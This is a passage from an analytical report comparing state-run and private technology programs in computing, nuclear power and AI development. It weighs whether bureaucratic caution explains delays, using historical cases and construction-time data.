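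CII is a weak test of state ownership, because private electrical companies held its shares. The state subsidised CII and steered public orders towards it. Its first large computer was an American design made under licence, and its own Iris 80 appeared at the start of the 1970s. The shareholders disagreed about how much to invest and which markets to enter. In 1973 CII joined Siemens and Philips in a European alliance, Unidata, but in 1975 a new French government abandoned the alliance and merged CII with Bull, which the American company Honeywell controlled at the time. Policy changes and disputes between owners therefore did more damage to CII than cautious reviews did.

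The French state took over the computer maker Bull in 1982. The company lost money every year from 1989 to 1994, and the European Commission approved about 11 billion francs of state aid. Public ownership didn't save Bull, but it is hard to show that it caused the losses. Private companies that depended on similar products were also failing as customers turned to cheap personal computers. Wang Laboratories went bankrupt in 1992, and Digital Equipment Corporation, once the world's second-largest computer maker, lost billions of dollars before Compaq bought it in 1998.

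While CII and Bull struggled, the French telephone administration quickly built one of the world's first mass online services. Its terminal, the Minitel, was a small screen and keyboard connected to the telephone line. The government approved the project in 1978, and the administration tested it in 2,500 homes near Paris in 1981. It then gave telephone subscribers free terminals, which they could use to look up numbers, book trains, read news and exchange messages. About three million were in use by the end of 1987.

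Private companies in the United States tried something similar and gave up. The newspaper publisher Knight-Ridder launched Viewtron in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986, after spending about $50 million and attracting around 20,000 subscribers. At first, customers had to buy an expensive terminal before there was much to do with it. The French state could avoid this problem because it owned the telephone network, could wait years to recover its investment, and expected to save on printed directories. It also let private businesses run most of the services and collected their charges through the telephone bill. Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll, in *Minitel* (2017), argue that this mix of public and private control was central to the system's success.

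State ownership did not guarantee success. The British Post Office opened Prestel, a service similar to Minitel, in 1979, three years before Minitel's commercial launch, but users had to pay for their equipment and Prestel never reached 100,000 subscribers. Minitel's success also became a disadvantage in the 1990s. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned in 1997 that it could hold back France's adoption of the internet. French users had less reason to switch because they already had an online service that worked, and the telephone company was still earning money from Minitel.

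From 1972, Louis Pouzin's team at a state research institute built Cyclades, an experimental network whose design influenced the internet. The telephone administration moved quickly on Minitel, but it did not favor Cyclades. It preferred its own network, Transpac, and the government ended Cyclades's funding in the late 1970s. As with OGAS, a public body protected its territory, but the telephone administration had the money and engineers to build an alternative.

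### Supercomputers and xAI's data centre

The US Energy Department buys its largest computers through contractor-operated laboratories. The laboratories usually sign contracts years before delivery, for machines that use chips the suppliers are still developing. Three recent machines were meant to reach an exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second.

| Machine and laboratory | Original contract | Date first planned | What happened |
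|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Argonne | 2015 | 2018 | Passed an exaflop in May 2024, opened to researchers in January 2025 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 2019 | 2021 | Passed an exaflop in May 2022 |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | 2019 | Delivery in late 2022, full use in late 2023 | Became the world's fastest listed computer in November 2024 |

Aurora's dates make the delay look a little longer than it was, because its supplier, Intel, originally agreed to build a much smaller machine. Intel then cancelled the chip it had planned to use. In 2017 the department replaced the order with one for an exaflop machine due in 2021, and Intel missed that date too after problems with its manufacturing process. Public officials chose a risky supplier and kept it, but the delay came from a private company's engineering. Frontier, built for the same department under much the same rules, used AMD chips and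 arrived roughly on schedule.

Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers, gives a similar explanation for late machines in general. Laboratories take calculated risks on technology nobody has built before, and some go badly. Taking such risks is close to the opposite of bureaucratic caution. A laboratory that bought only finished chips would be late less often, but its computers would probably be less advanced.

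xAI did buy finished chips for its Memphis data centre, which it also named Colossus and built in a reported 122 days. The company says it doubled the number of chips, to 200,000, in another 92 days. El Capitan took more than five years from contract to completion, but the two periods measure different things. The main El Capitan chip didn't exist when Livermore signed its contract, while Nvidia was already selling xAI's chips in large numbers. xAI also started with an empty factory instead of a bare site.

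xAI moved quickly partly by doing things that a federal laboratory would find difficult. The local grid couldn't provide enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines and ran them without air pollution permits, arguing that temporary equipment didn't need permits. Environmental lawyers disputed this, and the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. A federal laboratory would normally have had to review the environmental effects of such a plan before starting. Public rules like this do cause delay, but they protect neighbours as well as officials.

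Money explains most of the difference in size. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers had risen from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent. They also estimated that El Capitan had roughly a fifth of the AI performance of xAI's data centre, which had cost several times as much. Congress could have closed some of that gap by providing more money, even if the laboratories had bought their computers no faster.

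A fairer test is a public laboratory that tries to install existing chips quickly. On 27 October 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced two AMD systems for Oak Ridge. It said that a new kind of partnership would allow one of them, Lux, to be built at "record speeds" and deployed in early 2026. MeriTalk reported the department's claim that this model would cut the time to build a supercomputer from years to months. Companies would put in some of the money and share the computing power. Lockwood understands that AMD will buy time on Lux from the laboratory. This arrangement should shorten the wait for money from Congress.

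Lux missed its promised date. It was still under construction in July 2026, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, and the first funded projects were expected to start using it in October, the month AMD also gave. An October start would come about a year after the announcement, several months later than the department had promised. Lux would still have been delivered far more quickly than Aurora or El Capitan, so the partnership does seem to have saved time, though much of the saving probably came from using finished chips.

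The reason for the slip is unclear. The first announcement said Lux would use Oracle's cloud technology, but Lockwood notes that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. Changing partners could easily have delayed Lux by several months, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The second Oak Ridge system, Discovery, is due in 2028, so it is too early to judge.

### Why the programs were late

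Fear of blame isn't the main documented cause of delay in any of these programs.

| Program | Who controlled it | Closest comparison | Most likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Post Office | American codebreaking machines | Little delay |
| ACE | National Physical Laboratory | Manchester and Cambridge universities | Too few engineers, poor management |
| SEAC | National Bureau of Standards | Univac, a private product | Little delay |
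| Soviet copies of System/360 | Soviet ministries | IBM | Weak component industry |
| OGAS | Never settled | ARPANET, a US military project | Rivalry between ministries, cost |
| Plan Calcul | Private shareholders with state support | IBM | Changing policy, divided owners |
| Minitel | Telephone administration | Viewtron, a private service | Little delay |
| Aurora | Contractor for the Energy Department | Frontier, under the same department | Intel's chip problems |
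| Lux | Contractor for the Energy Department | xAI's data centre | Unclear |

The documents may understate caution, because officials rarely write down that they delayed something to protect themselves. The Treasury's small first payment for the ACE and the Soviet choice of a proven design could both reflect that motive. But state projects differed from each other at least as much as they differed from private ones. Manchester beat NPL, Frontier beat Aurora, and Minitel did far better than Prestel, and none of the three winners was a private company. An AI developer's speed therefore probably depends less on who owns it than on who runs it, whether it has enough good engineers, and how hard a machine or model it is trying to build.

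The quick projects usually had one powerful sponsor. Churchill's office got the Post Office its components, ARPA paid for the computers it wanted to link, and the French telephone administration owned both the network and the terminals. A state AI developer backed by one determined minister could probably move quickly too. If several departments had to agree on its budget, staff and releases, it might be slow even if none of them were especially cautious. The argument from bureaucratic caution doesn't account for this delay, which depends on how a government divides control of the developer.

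Rivalry between departments doesn't necessarily disappear when a government feels threatened. Soviet leaders knew that the United States was ahead in computing, and the ministries still refused to cooperate on OGAS. The Colossus engineers, by contrast, had a war to win and Churchill's personal backing. A government in an AI race might resemble either case, depending on whether its leader was willing to overrule the departments.

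These examples can't show how often state programs are slow, because people remember failures better than successes. Suppose 30 of 100 state computing programs go badly, and historians write about half of those but only a tenth of the other 70. Readers would know of 15 failures and 7 successes, and would conclude that about two-thirds of state programs fail, when only 30 percent do. Legislators and auditors add to the effect by investigating projects that go wrong.

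Judging state computing programs by their famous failures overlooks routine successes like those at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) reports that it has installed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004, and that each of the last four was the fastest in the world in its time. The laboratory has an interest in advertising its record, but the world rankings are public. Few people outside the field could name any of these machines, while Healthcare.gov became a standard example of government incompetence.

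Private failures can be harder to see than state failures, because a company that cancels a product often has no duty to explain why. Secrecy can also hide state successes. Copeland and Proudfoot note that the British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s and released the full account only in 2000. Anyone judging the British state's record in 1960 would have known about the long struggle to build the ACE, but not that government engineers had built Colossus, a larger electronic machine, during the war in a fraction of the time.

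## The record of state nuclear programs

The US government was slow at first and then very fast at building an atomic bomb. In October 1939 it set up a committee to look into the idea. It then spent two years mostly on small experiments, and it tested a weapon in July 1945. The government was in charge throughout, so something other than ownership must explain the change of pace.

### From a committee to the Manhattan Project

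President Franklin Roosevelt created the Uranium Committee after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might develop a bomb. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. The first grant, $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University, came in February 1940. The committee met again in April and agreed that the research should continue, but it wanted to proceed only on a small scale, "a step or two at a time", according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*.

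The committee had some reason for doubt, because many physicists still thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, too much for any aircraft to carry. But $6,000 was a tiny sum even then, and a much larger grant would have been a cheap way to test whether they were right.

The British government got an answer sooner from its own committee. In March 1940 two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, might be enough for a bomb. The MAUD Committee, which Britain set up that spring, had concluded by July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Britain had the better calculation and was already at war, so its committee had more reason to hurry.

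Washington didn't reply to the British report for weeks, so Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why. The Nuclear Museum quotes his account of discovering that Briggs had put the British reports in a safe without showing them to the committee. The safe probably caused less delay than this story suggests, though people often tell it as an example of bureaucracy at its worst. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Vannevar Bush, who by then ran the government's wartime research, and his deputy James Conant had received a draft of the report in July. Briggs also seems to have worried more about secrecy than blame.

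Bush had already begun to work around Briggs. When the physicist Ernest Lawrence complained about the committee in the spring of 1941, Bush made him an adviser to it, and Berkeley soon received money for plutonium research, according to Atomic Archive. By the end of the year Bush had decided on an "all out" effort and concluded that the uranium group was not properly organised for one, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. He sent Roosevelt the final scientific review on 27 November and reorganised the work in December without waiting for a reply, which, according to the Nuclear Museum (2014), did not come until 19 January 1942.

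That was one of four reorganisations between June 1940 and June 1942. Conant found that the uranium group had become too large to act, so he usually asked a few of its members for advice instead. The Army took over building production plants in the summer of 1942, and General Leslie Groves took charge that September.

| | 1940 | 1942 to 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | One research topic among many | The highest wartime claim on scarce materials |
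| Money | A first grant of $6,000 | About $2 billion in total |
| Purchasing rules | Peacetime rules | Contracts without competition, under emergency powers |
| Who did the work | University scientists on small grants | Companies and universities running government plants and laboratories |
| Authority | A part-time committee | One general, supervised by a handful of people |

These changes came too close together for anyone to measure their separate effects. High priority probably made most of the others possible, since a government is unlikely to give a general $2 billion and waive its purchasing rules for a project it considers unimportant. Groves also paid for several methods of producing bomb material before anyone knew which would work. That was expensive, but it meant one failure couldn't stop the project.

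The chemical company DuPont built the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington state, in about a year. The physicists had designed it with 1,500 channels for uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers insisted on 2,004 as a safety margin. When the reactor started in September 1944, it soon shut down because a by-product absorbed the neutrons that kept it running. The operators overcame this by loading fuel into the extra channels. Without the engineers' caution, the project might have lost many months.

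The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that governments do not keep their normal rules when the stakes rise. But the US government took two years to treat the bomb as urgent, and did so only after British scientists had shown that a bomb was feasible. Officials deciding about AI today can already see what the technology does, so they might need much less persuading.

### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover's nuclear submarine program moved almost as quickly as the Manhattan Project without the pressure of a world war, although the Cold War gave it some urgency. Congress authorised the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, in 1951. Its prototype reactor ran successfully in Idaho in March 1953, and the submarine went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

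Rickover ran reactor development for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had inherited the wartime bomb program. One office could therefore make decisions that two agencies would normally have had to negotiate. Westinghouse developed the reactor at a government laboratory, and a private shipyard built the submarine. Rickover also had the prototype built in a section of submarine hull while work on the real submarine was under way, which saved time but would have been costly if the prototype had failed.

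The program was fast despite strict checks. In September 1954 a steam pipe burst during tests at the dock, and investigators found that it was the wrong type. Rickover had the builders tear out and replace all the suspect piping, although this delayed the first voyage.

Other military reactor programs did much worse. The Air Force and the AEC spent about 15 years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew, and President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The project changed direction repeatedly and had no equivalent of Rickover. But it faced a much harder engineering problem, because a reactor with enough shielding to protect the crew is extremely heavy for an aircraft.

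Rickover's group then built the first full-scale US nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had decided that a reactor for an aircraft carrier would be too expensive, and the AEC saw a chance to turn the design into a civilian plant. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the agency considered Rickover's team the quickest and surest way to get one built. Work on the site began in September 1954, and the station produced electricity in December 1957. The project was quick, but its cost rose from Westinghouse's first estimate of $37.8 million to about $100 million by the time the plant opened, and the government had paid 95 percent of the bill, according to Time's *Atomic Power*.

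### Whether the Atomic Energy Commission held nuclear power back

Some critics of AI nationalisation cite the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a warning. In *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, published in The Hill, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform argued that the agency put weapons ahead of cheap electricity and that its environmental record discredited nuclear power. He was replying to proposals to use the AEC as a model for AI, with the government owning the infrastructure and private companies operating it.

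Erwin is right about the weapons. The AEC had a legal monopoly on nuclear technology from 1946 to 1954, and Holl and colleagues found that the United States devoted virtually all its atomic resources to defence between 1946 and 1952. Uranium was also scarce. In 1954, naval and Air Force reactors still took up so much of the budget, staff and laboratory space that the AEC called everything left over its "civilian power program".

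This supports a narrower claim than the one about bureaucratic caution. The AEC developed bombs and submarine reactors quickly while it neglected power stations. A government that owned an AI developer might likewise assign its best researchers to military work, which would delay new products for the public even while research moved fast.

Companies did not rush to build reactors after Congress ended the monopoly in August 1954, which suggests that the monopoly had not been the main obstacle. A few months later, the AEC invited proposals and offered to lend fuel and help with research. It received four proposals, two of which were really for government projects with some private participation. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner and a firm supporter of free enterprise, had already reported that interested companies all wanted the government to pay in one way or another, according to Time.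 Time also reported that 58 companies had pledged an estimated $358 million towards reactors by the spring of 1956, but that critics still accused industry of dragging its feet.

A 1956 bill by Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield of California would have directed the AEC to build six large nuclear power projects in different parts of the country. Gore said that losing the race for nuclear power to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic". Senator Estes Kefauver, who was running for president, complained that the country had fallen behind Britain and France as well, and blamed the Eisenhower administration for insisting on leaving commercial reactors to private industry. That summer the Democratic convention accused the AEC of being too slow, secretive and cautious.

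The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, fought the bill because he suspected that Democrats wanted an "atomic TVA". Private utilities disliked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal company that sells electricity in the South. The bill passed the Senate easily but lost by 12 votes in the House. In December, Strauss proposed five more reactors by mid-1962, with private industry getting the first chance to build them, the New Zealand newspaper Press (1956) reported.

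Caution was only part of the reason the AEC held back. Time described the agency as wanting to go slowly and wait for private enterprise to take the initiative, and Eisenhower was unwilling to spend large sums on civilian reactors. The agency's leaders could have built power stations sooner, but they believed private companies should own them. Congressional oversight mostly pushed the agency to go faster, rather than causing the delay that the bureaucratic argument implies.

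Private companies had good reasons to hesitate too. Coal was cheap, nobody had shown that a reactor could compete with it, and no insurer would cover the full cost of a serious accident. In 1957 Congress capped the companies' liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of their private insurance. Some companies did go ahead, including the group behind the Dresden reactor near Chicago. It withdrew from the AEC's subsidy program, built the plant anyway, and connected it to the grid in 1960, about four years after construction started.

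The British government had already built a nuclear power station faster. It started work on Calder Hall in 1953 and had it supplying electricity three years later, though the plant's main purpose was to make plutonium for bombs. The early start didn't help Britain for long, because it kept building gas-cooled reactors for decades before deciding that water-cooled designs like Rickover's were better. The United States lost the race that worried Gore, but its designs came to dominate the world market.

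American utilities started ordering large numbers of reactors in the mid-1960s, once manufacturers offered them at fixed prices that seemed competitive with coal. Utilities had ordered nearly all of today's reactors by the end of 1973, while the AEC was still the regulator, although Erwin credits its successor, which began work in 1975, with allowing most of them to be built.

### Building times by owner

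Hundreds of reactors have entered service since then, under both public and private owners, so their construction times offer a broader test than a few famous projects. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022) compiles data on every commercial reactor that had begun construction by April 2021. It measures construction time from the first foundation concrete to commercial operation, excluding periods when all work had stopped.

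| Reactors | Main owners | Average building time |
|---|---|---|
| World | Mixed | 7.4 years |
| East Asia | Mixed | 5.5 years |
| Japan | Private utilities | 4.7 years |
| France, begun before 1980 | State | 6.2 years |
| France, begun in 1980 or later | State | 9.0 years |

Neither kind of owner was consistently faster in these averages. Japan's private utilities were the fastest in the table, and France's state utility was faster than the world average before 1980 and slower afterwards.

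France decided in 1974, after the oil shock, to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Électricité de France (EDF), which the state owned outright, began about fifty reactors over the next decade. It acted as its own engineering firm, bought from a single supplier, and built long series of nearly identical plants. US utilities chose among four main suppliers, and about 20 engineering firms adapted the designs for different customers.

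Repeating a design can save a lot of money. Benson cites research by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel implying that costs fall by about 10 percent each time the same engineering firm doubles the number of reactors it has built to the same design. If the first one costs *C*, the *n*th costs

*C* × 0.9^(log₂ *n*).

One firm that builds 16 copies would therefore build the last for about 66 percent of the first one's cost. If four firms built four copies each, each firm's last copy would cost 81 percent as much as its first. The research also linked standard designs to shorter building times. A state monopoly makes this repetition easy, but a private monopoly or a group of utilities that agreed on one design could do the same.

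France's advantage didn't last. Later French reactors were larger and more complex, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected, which gave EDF less reason to hurry. In *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardisation*, Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016) found that countries built reactors faster when they were richer, when their economies were about to grow, and when oil was expensive. Demand can therefore change the pace of construction under either state or private ownership.

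Britain also had a state buyer, but no standard design. In 1965 its state electricity board chose a new type, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, for the Dungeness B power station. A private consortium won the contract with an unfinished design, in which each reactor was about twenty times the size of the prototype. The consortium collapsed in 1969, and the plant, which was due to open in 1970, didn't supply electricity until 1983. Other consortia built different versions of the same reactor type. Construction of two later stations, Torness and Heysham 2, began in 1980 with a more settled design and took about eight years. The electricity board's mistake at Dungeness was to take too large a technical risk, which is hard to blame on excessive caution.

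TVA began building Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee in 1973 and stopped in 1985, after demand had grown much less than it expected and safety problems had shut its other reactors. It resumed construction in 2007 and connected the reactor to the grid in 2016. Excluding the 22-year suspension, the project took about 21 years. But TVA had earlier built Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama in about seven years, so federal ownership didn't always make it slow.

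Private US utilities also had long delays. Pacific Gas and Electric began building the Diablo Canyon plant in California in 1968 and had largely finished it by 1973, but it did not enter commercial operation until 1985. Protesters and state agencies had pressed for more scrutiny of the earthquake risk, and the company had to strengthen the plant. US utilities cancelled more than 120 reactor orders as demand slowed, costs rose and the rules became stricter. Private utilities still had to answer to public regulators, as would a private AI lab building a large data centre.

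Benson mainly attributes differences in construction time between countries to local power. Reactors took about 18 months longer to build in federal countries than in countries with a single central government. After adjusting for design and other factors, Benson found that a large increase in local autonomy (one standard deviation) was associated with about 9.5 percent longer construction, or eight months for a typical large reactor. The link disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model, so differences in design may explain it.

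Lambert (2021), in *The decline of civil nuclear power programs*, argues that state ownership has a direct effect on reactor construction. In a comparison of ten countries, Lambert found that those with state-owned nuclear companies finished more of their reactors and built them faster, the opposite of what we would expect if state ownership caused bureaucratic delay. However, Lambert noticed the pattern while collecting the data and then tested it on many of the same countries, which makes it more likely to be a coincidence. Governments that want a lot of nuclear power may also be more likely to create state companies to build it, so political commitment could explain both the companies and the speed.

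Private nuclear industries have also rarely developed without much state involvement. The Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, found that every country with an established industry, except the United States, started with significant government ownership or government-regulated private utilities. Even the United States may not be a real exception, because regulators set the prices that most of its utilities could charge.

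Construction time has another weakness as a test of bureaucracy. It is measured from the first pouring of concrete, but many official delays come earlier, while the owner looks for a site and applies for permission. Japan's average looks less impressive once failed plans are included. Nearly half of its proposed sites were never built on, often because local people objected, so its utilities built mainly where communities had already agreed.

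### The same design under different owners

Two recent reactor models, the American AP1000 and the mainly French EPR, have each had both public and private owners. Comparing reactors of the same model holds the basic design fairly constant.

| Reactor | Owner | Construction began | First electricity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000, Sanmen 1, China | State company | April 2009 | June 2018 | 9.2 years |
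| AP1000, Vogtle 3, United States | Mainly private and cooperative utilities | March 2013 | March 2023 | 10 years |
| EPR, Taishan 1, China | State companies | November 2009 | June 2018 | 8.6 years |
| EPR, Olkiluoto 3, Finland | Industrial companies and utilities | August 2005 | March 2022 | 16.6 years |
| EPR, Flamanville 3, France | EDF, under state control | December 2007 | December 2024 | 17 years |

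The two AP1000s took a similar time to build, although the Chinese builders started first and had less experience to learn from. Build times for the EPRs vary far more, but not according to ownership. France's state-controlled company took as long as the Finnish owners and about twice as long as the Chinese owners. French state-controlled companies also designed the EPR and led construction in Finland, so Olkiluoto isn't a purely private project.

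China had been building reactors continuously, which gave it experienced workers and suppliers. France hadn't started one for more than 15 years before Flamanville 3, and the United States had gone even longer. An industry that stops building loses skills that a new owner can't restore quickly. An AI lab that lost its researchers after a state takeover would have the same problem.

Georgia Power, a private company, and its partners also had to wait for a public regulator before they could start building the Vogtle reactors. They applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012, almost four years later.

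China's state companies are now the best evidence that public owners can build quickly. At Tianwan 6, they went from first concrete in 2016 to first electricity in 2021, in less than five years. According to Power Magazine, it was the only one of the 18 reactors connected to the world's grids between 2021 and 2023 to start on time. Other Chinese reactors connected in those years were late, including an experimental gas-cooled reactor at Shidaowan that took nine years. China's speed with familiar designs therefore doesn't fully extend to new ones. A frontier AI developer is always building something new, though it can use the same data centres for several generations of models.

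Benson argues that reactors making both electricity and plutonium were built exceptionally quickly because governments wanted the plutonium for Cold War weapons. States owned most of those reactors, which fits the worry about states racing much better than the argument that bureaucracy slows them down. How fast a government builds a reactor is also a poor guide to how safely it will run, as the Soviet design used at Chernobyl was quicker to build on average than any other major type.

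### Reactors that changed hands

Comparing the same reactor before and after a sale avoids most of the differences between countries and designs. In the United States, many states began to deregulate electricity in the late 1990s, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) made this comparison and found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down.

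They measured each reactor's monthly electricity output from 1970 to 2009 as a share of its design capacity. They compared the 48 reactors that changed hands with the 55 that didn't, controlling for lasting differences between reactors and for industry-wide changes. The reactors that changed hands had been doing worse in the late 1990s, partly because several had been shut for more than a year, but leaving out those long shutdowns made little difference to the result.

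The increase in output after the sale of 48 reactors can't isolate the effect of state ownership, though a critic could cite it as proof that private owners run complex technology better. Private utilities already owned 46 of the reactors, according to a list of the sales in a 2011 draft by Davis and Wolfram. Only FitzPatrick and Indian Point 3, which the New York Power Authority sold in 2000, had a public owner. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the increase with data from additional years, and it defines these sales as moving plants from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent power producers. The results therefore show what happened when mostly private owners faced different incentives.

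Under the old system, regulators let a utility charge customers enough to cover its costs and earn a return on its investment, regardless of how well its reactors ran. If a reactor shut down, the utility could use more expensive power stations and pass most of the cost on to customers, whereas an independent owner lost the income. Davis and Wolfram estimated that each extra hour of operation was worth about $120,000 at a typical plant with two reactors, so a new owner had good reason to finish repairs quickly. A state AI developer whose costs the government always covered might become slack as the old private utilities did, because of weak incentives rather than fear of blame.

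*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) extended the American analysis to almost all the world's reactors and found large improvements after deregulation in the United States and Canada, but modest ones or none elsewhere. The Canadian improvement is hard to attribute to private ownership, because Ontario's government still owns the eight reactors at the Bruce power station and leases them to a private operator. This resembles the arrangement at a contractor-operated laboratory.

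The performance of French reactors has changed greatly under continued state control. In the early 1990s, researchers found that French reactors were more reliable than American ones, and credited standard designs and a single national company that could spread lessons between plants. Between 2009 and 2018, US reactors were available 92 percent of the time and French ones 73 percent. The ageing French plants still had largely standard designs and the same operator, so these advantages evidently weren't enough to keep them ahead.

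Governments can also improve the performance of state-owned companies without selling them. Benson cites a study of India, where some states moved their coal power stations from large state utilities into separate companies that the states still owned. Unplanned shutdowns fell by 25 percent, and the plants were available 10 percent more of the time. A government could try something similar with an AI developer by giving it separate accounts and judging its managers on results, although research progress is much harder to measure than electricity output.

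## How state-owned and publicly funded AI developers have performed

Several governments own or fund AI developers, but none of these developers was at the frontier in late 2026. Schneier and Sanders (2023), who support public AI, conceded in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* that a public program might bring "lower quality and slower innovation" because of ethical scrutiny, political constraints and weaker competition. They thought wider access to the technology would outweigh these disadvantages.

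| Developer | Tie to the state | Main AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII), United Arab Emirates | Part of an Abu Dhabi government council | Falcon models |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Owned mainly by the state's investment fund | Data centres and ALLaM, an Arabic model |
| Sber, Russia | The state holds half the shares plus one | GigaChat |
| China Telecom | A central state company controls it | TeleChat models |
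| Beijing Academy of AI | A non-profit institute with city and national backing | Wu Dao, and later open models |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Two federal universities and a national computing centre | Open multilingual models |
| GPT-NL, Netherlands | Public and non-profit bodies with ministry funding | A Dutch language model |
| Genesis Mission, United States | The Energy Department runs it through its laboratories | AI for scientific research |

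The first four are state developers in the full sense because a government can direct each of them. Schneier and Sanders also count Switzerland among the countries that already operate public AI labs, but the Swiss universities largely govern themselves.

The Genesis Mission is a poor test of whether a government can build a frontier model, because it gets much of its AI from private labs. The Energy Department signed agreements in December 2025 with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government-run program can still have short deadlines. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025 gave the department 270 days to demonstrate a first working capability. However, one of the program's computers, Lux, missed its promised date.

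### Falcon's quick start

TII was one of the faster public developers. In May 2023 it released Falcon 40B, which soon led a widely used ranking of open models. On 6 September it released Falcon 180B, then the largest openly available language model, which it had trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon.

TII's Falcon 180B scored about 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. This was similar to the score of the model behind the original ChatGPT, which had launched roughly nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already scored 86 percent in March 2023.

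The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) showed few signs of bureaucratic caution. It trained its Falcon models mostly on text collected from the web. Its first licence for Falcon 40B required large commercial users to pay royalties, but TII replaced it with a free licence within about a week. TII is a public body, but it had plenty of money and few people to satisfy, so it could evidently change its mind quickly.

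TII did not remain among the leading developers. Its Falcon 3 models, released in December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One possible reason is that the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to the Emirates in late 2023. TII may also have preferred models that run on cheap hardware. Humain has also needed American permission, and got approval in November 2025 to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips. The officials who slowed these purchases worked for the United States, not for the governments that owned the developers.

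### Why Apertus trails private models

The Swiss model Apertus is better documented, because its developers published their data, code and methods. Meyer and Anchisi (2025) announced it on 9 July 2025 in *A language model built for the public good*, and EPFL, one of the two universities involved, gave late summer as the release date. It came out on 2 September.

Safety checks did not delay the release of Apertus. Its developers tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons, medical disinformation or propaganda. They found room for improvement, but nothing that "warranted the delay of the model release" (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

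The developers were much more cautious about data. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. The Apertus team followed the instructions in force in January 2025, even for pages that others had collected years earlier, before the owners objected. It also removed personal information and text with restrictive licences. During training, it hid some of each passage from the model so that it couldn't memorise whole documents.

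The largest Apertus model scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of the same size released nine months earlier, scored 87.5 percent in the same tests. Apertus roughly matched the original ChatGPT's score 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, though the 33-month figure is rough because MMLU is an old test and developers run it in different ways. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at a Swiss company that uses Apertus, put it about two years behind the best US models.

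A shortage of chips for the final training run doesn't explain the gap. The computation needed to train a model is approximately

6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of words that the model reads. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

| Model | Developer | Release | Computation (10²⁴ operations) | MMLU |
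|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | TII, a state institute | September 2023 | 3.8 | About 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta, a private company | December 2024 | About 6.3 | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, a private company | December 2024 | 3.3 | 88.5% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss federal universities | September 2025 | 6.7 | 69.6% |

Apertus was trained with about as much computation as Llama 3.3 and twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. These figures exclude earlier experiments, where the private companies probably had a large advantage. Meta also had a much bigger model that it could use to improve smaller ones.

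The data rules may have reduced performance less than one would expect. In 2025, Dongyang Fan, who contributed to Apertus, and colleagues trained small models with and without the text that website owners had withdrawn. Leaving out this text made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, though leaving out major publishers harmed performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, nevertheless told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data and that this affects performance. Damiano Binaghi, a colleague of Magnolfi's who also works with Apertus, expected only a slight loss of quality.

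OLMo 2, from an American non-profit institute, also has public training data. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 77.9 percent on MMLU in the tests by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, although its developers used only about a fifth as much computation as Apertus's developers did. Openness alone therefore can't explain Apertus's low score. Apertus did slightly better than OLMo 2 on a multilingual version of the test, probably because about 40 percent of its training text was in languages other than English. But Meta's Llama 3.3 scored about 15 points higher than both on that version, so the choice of languages doesn't explain the gap between Apertus and Llama.

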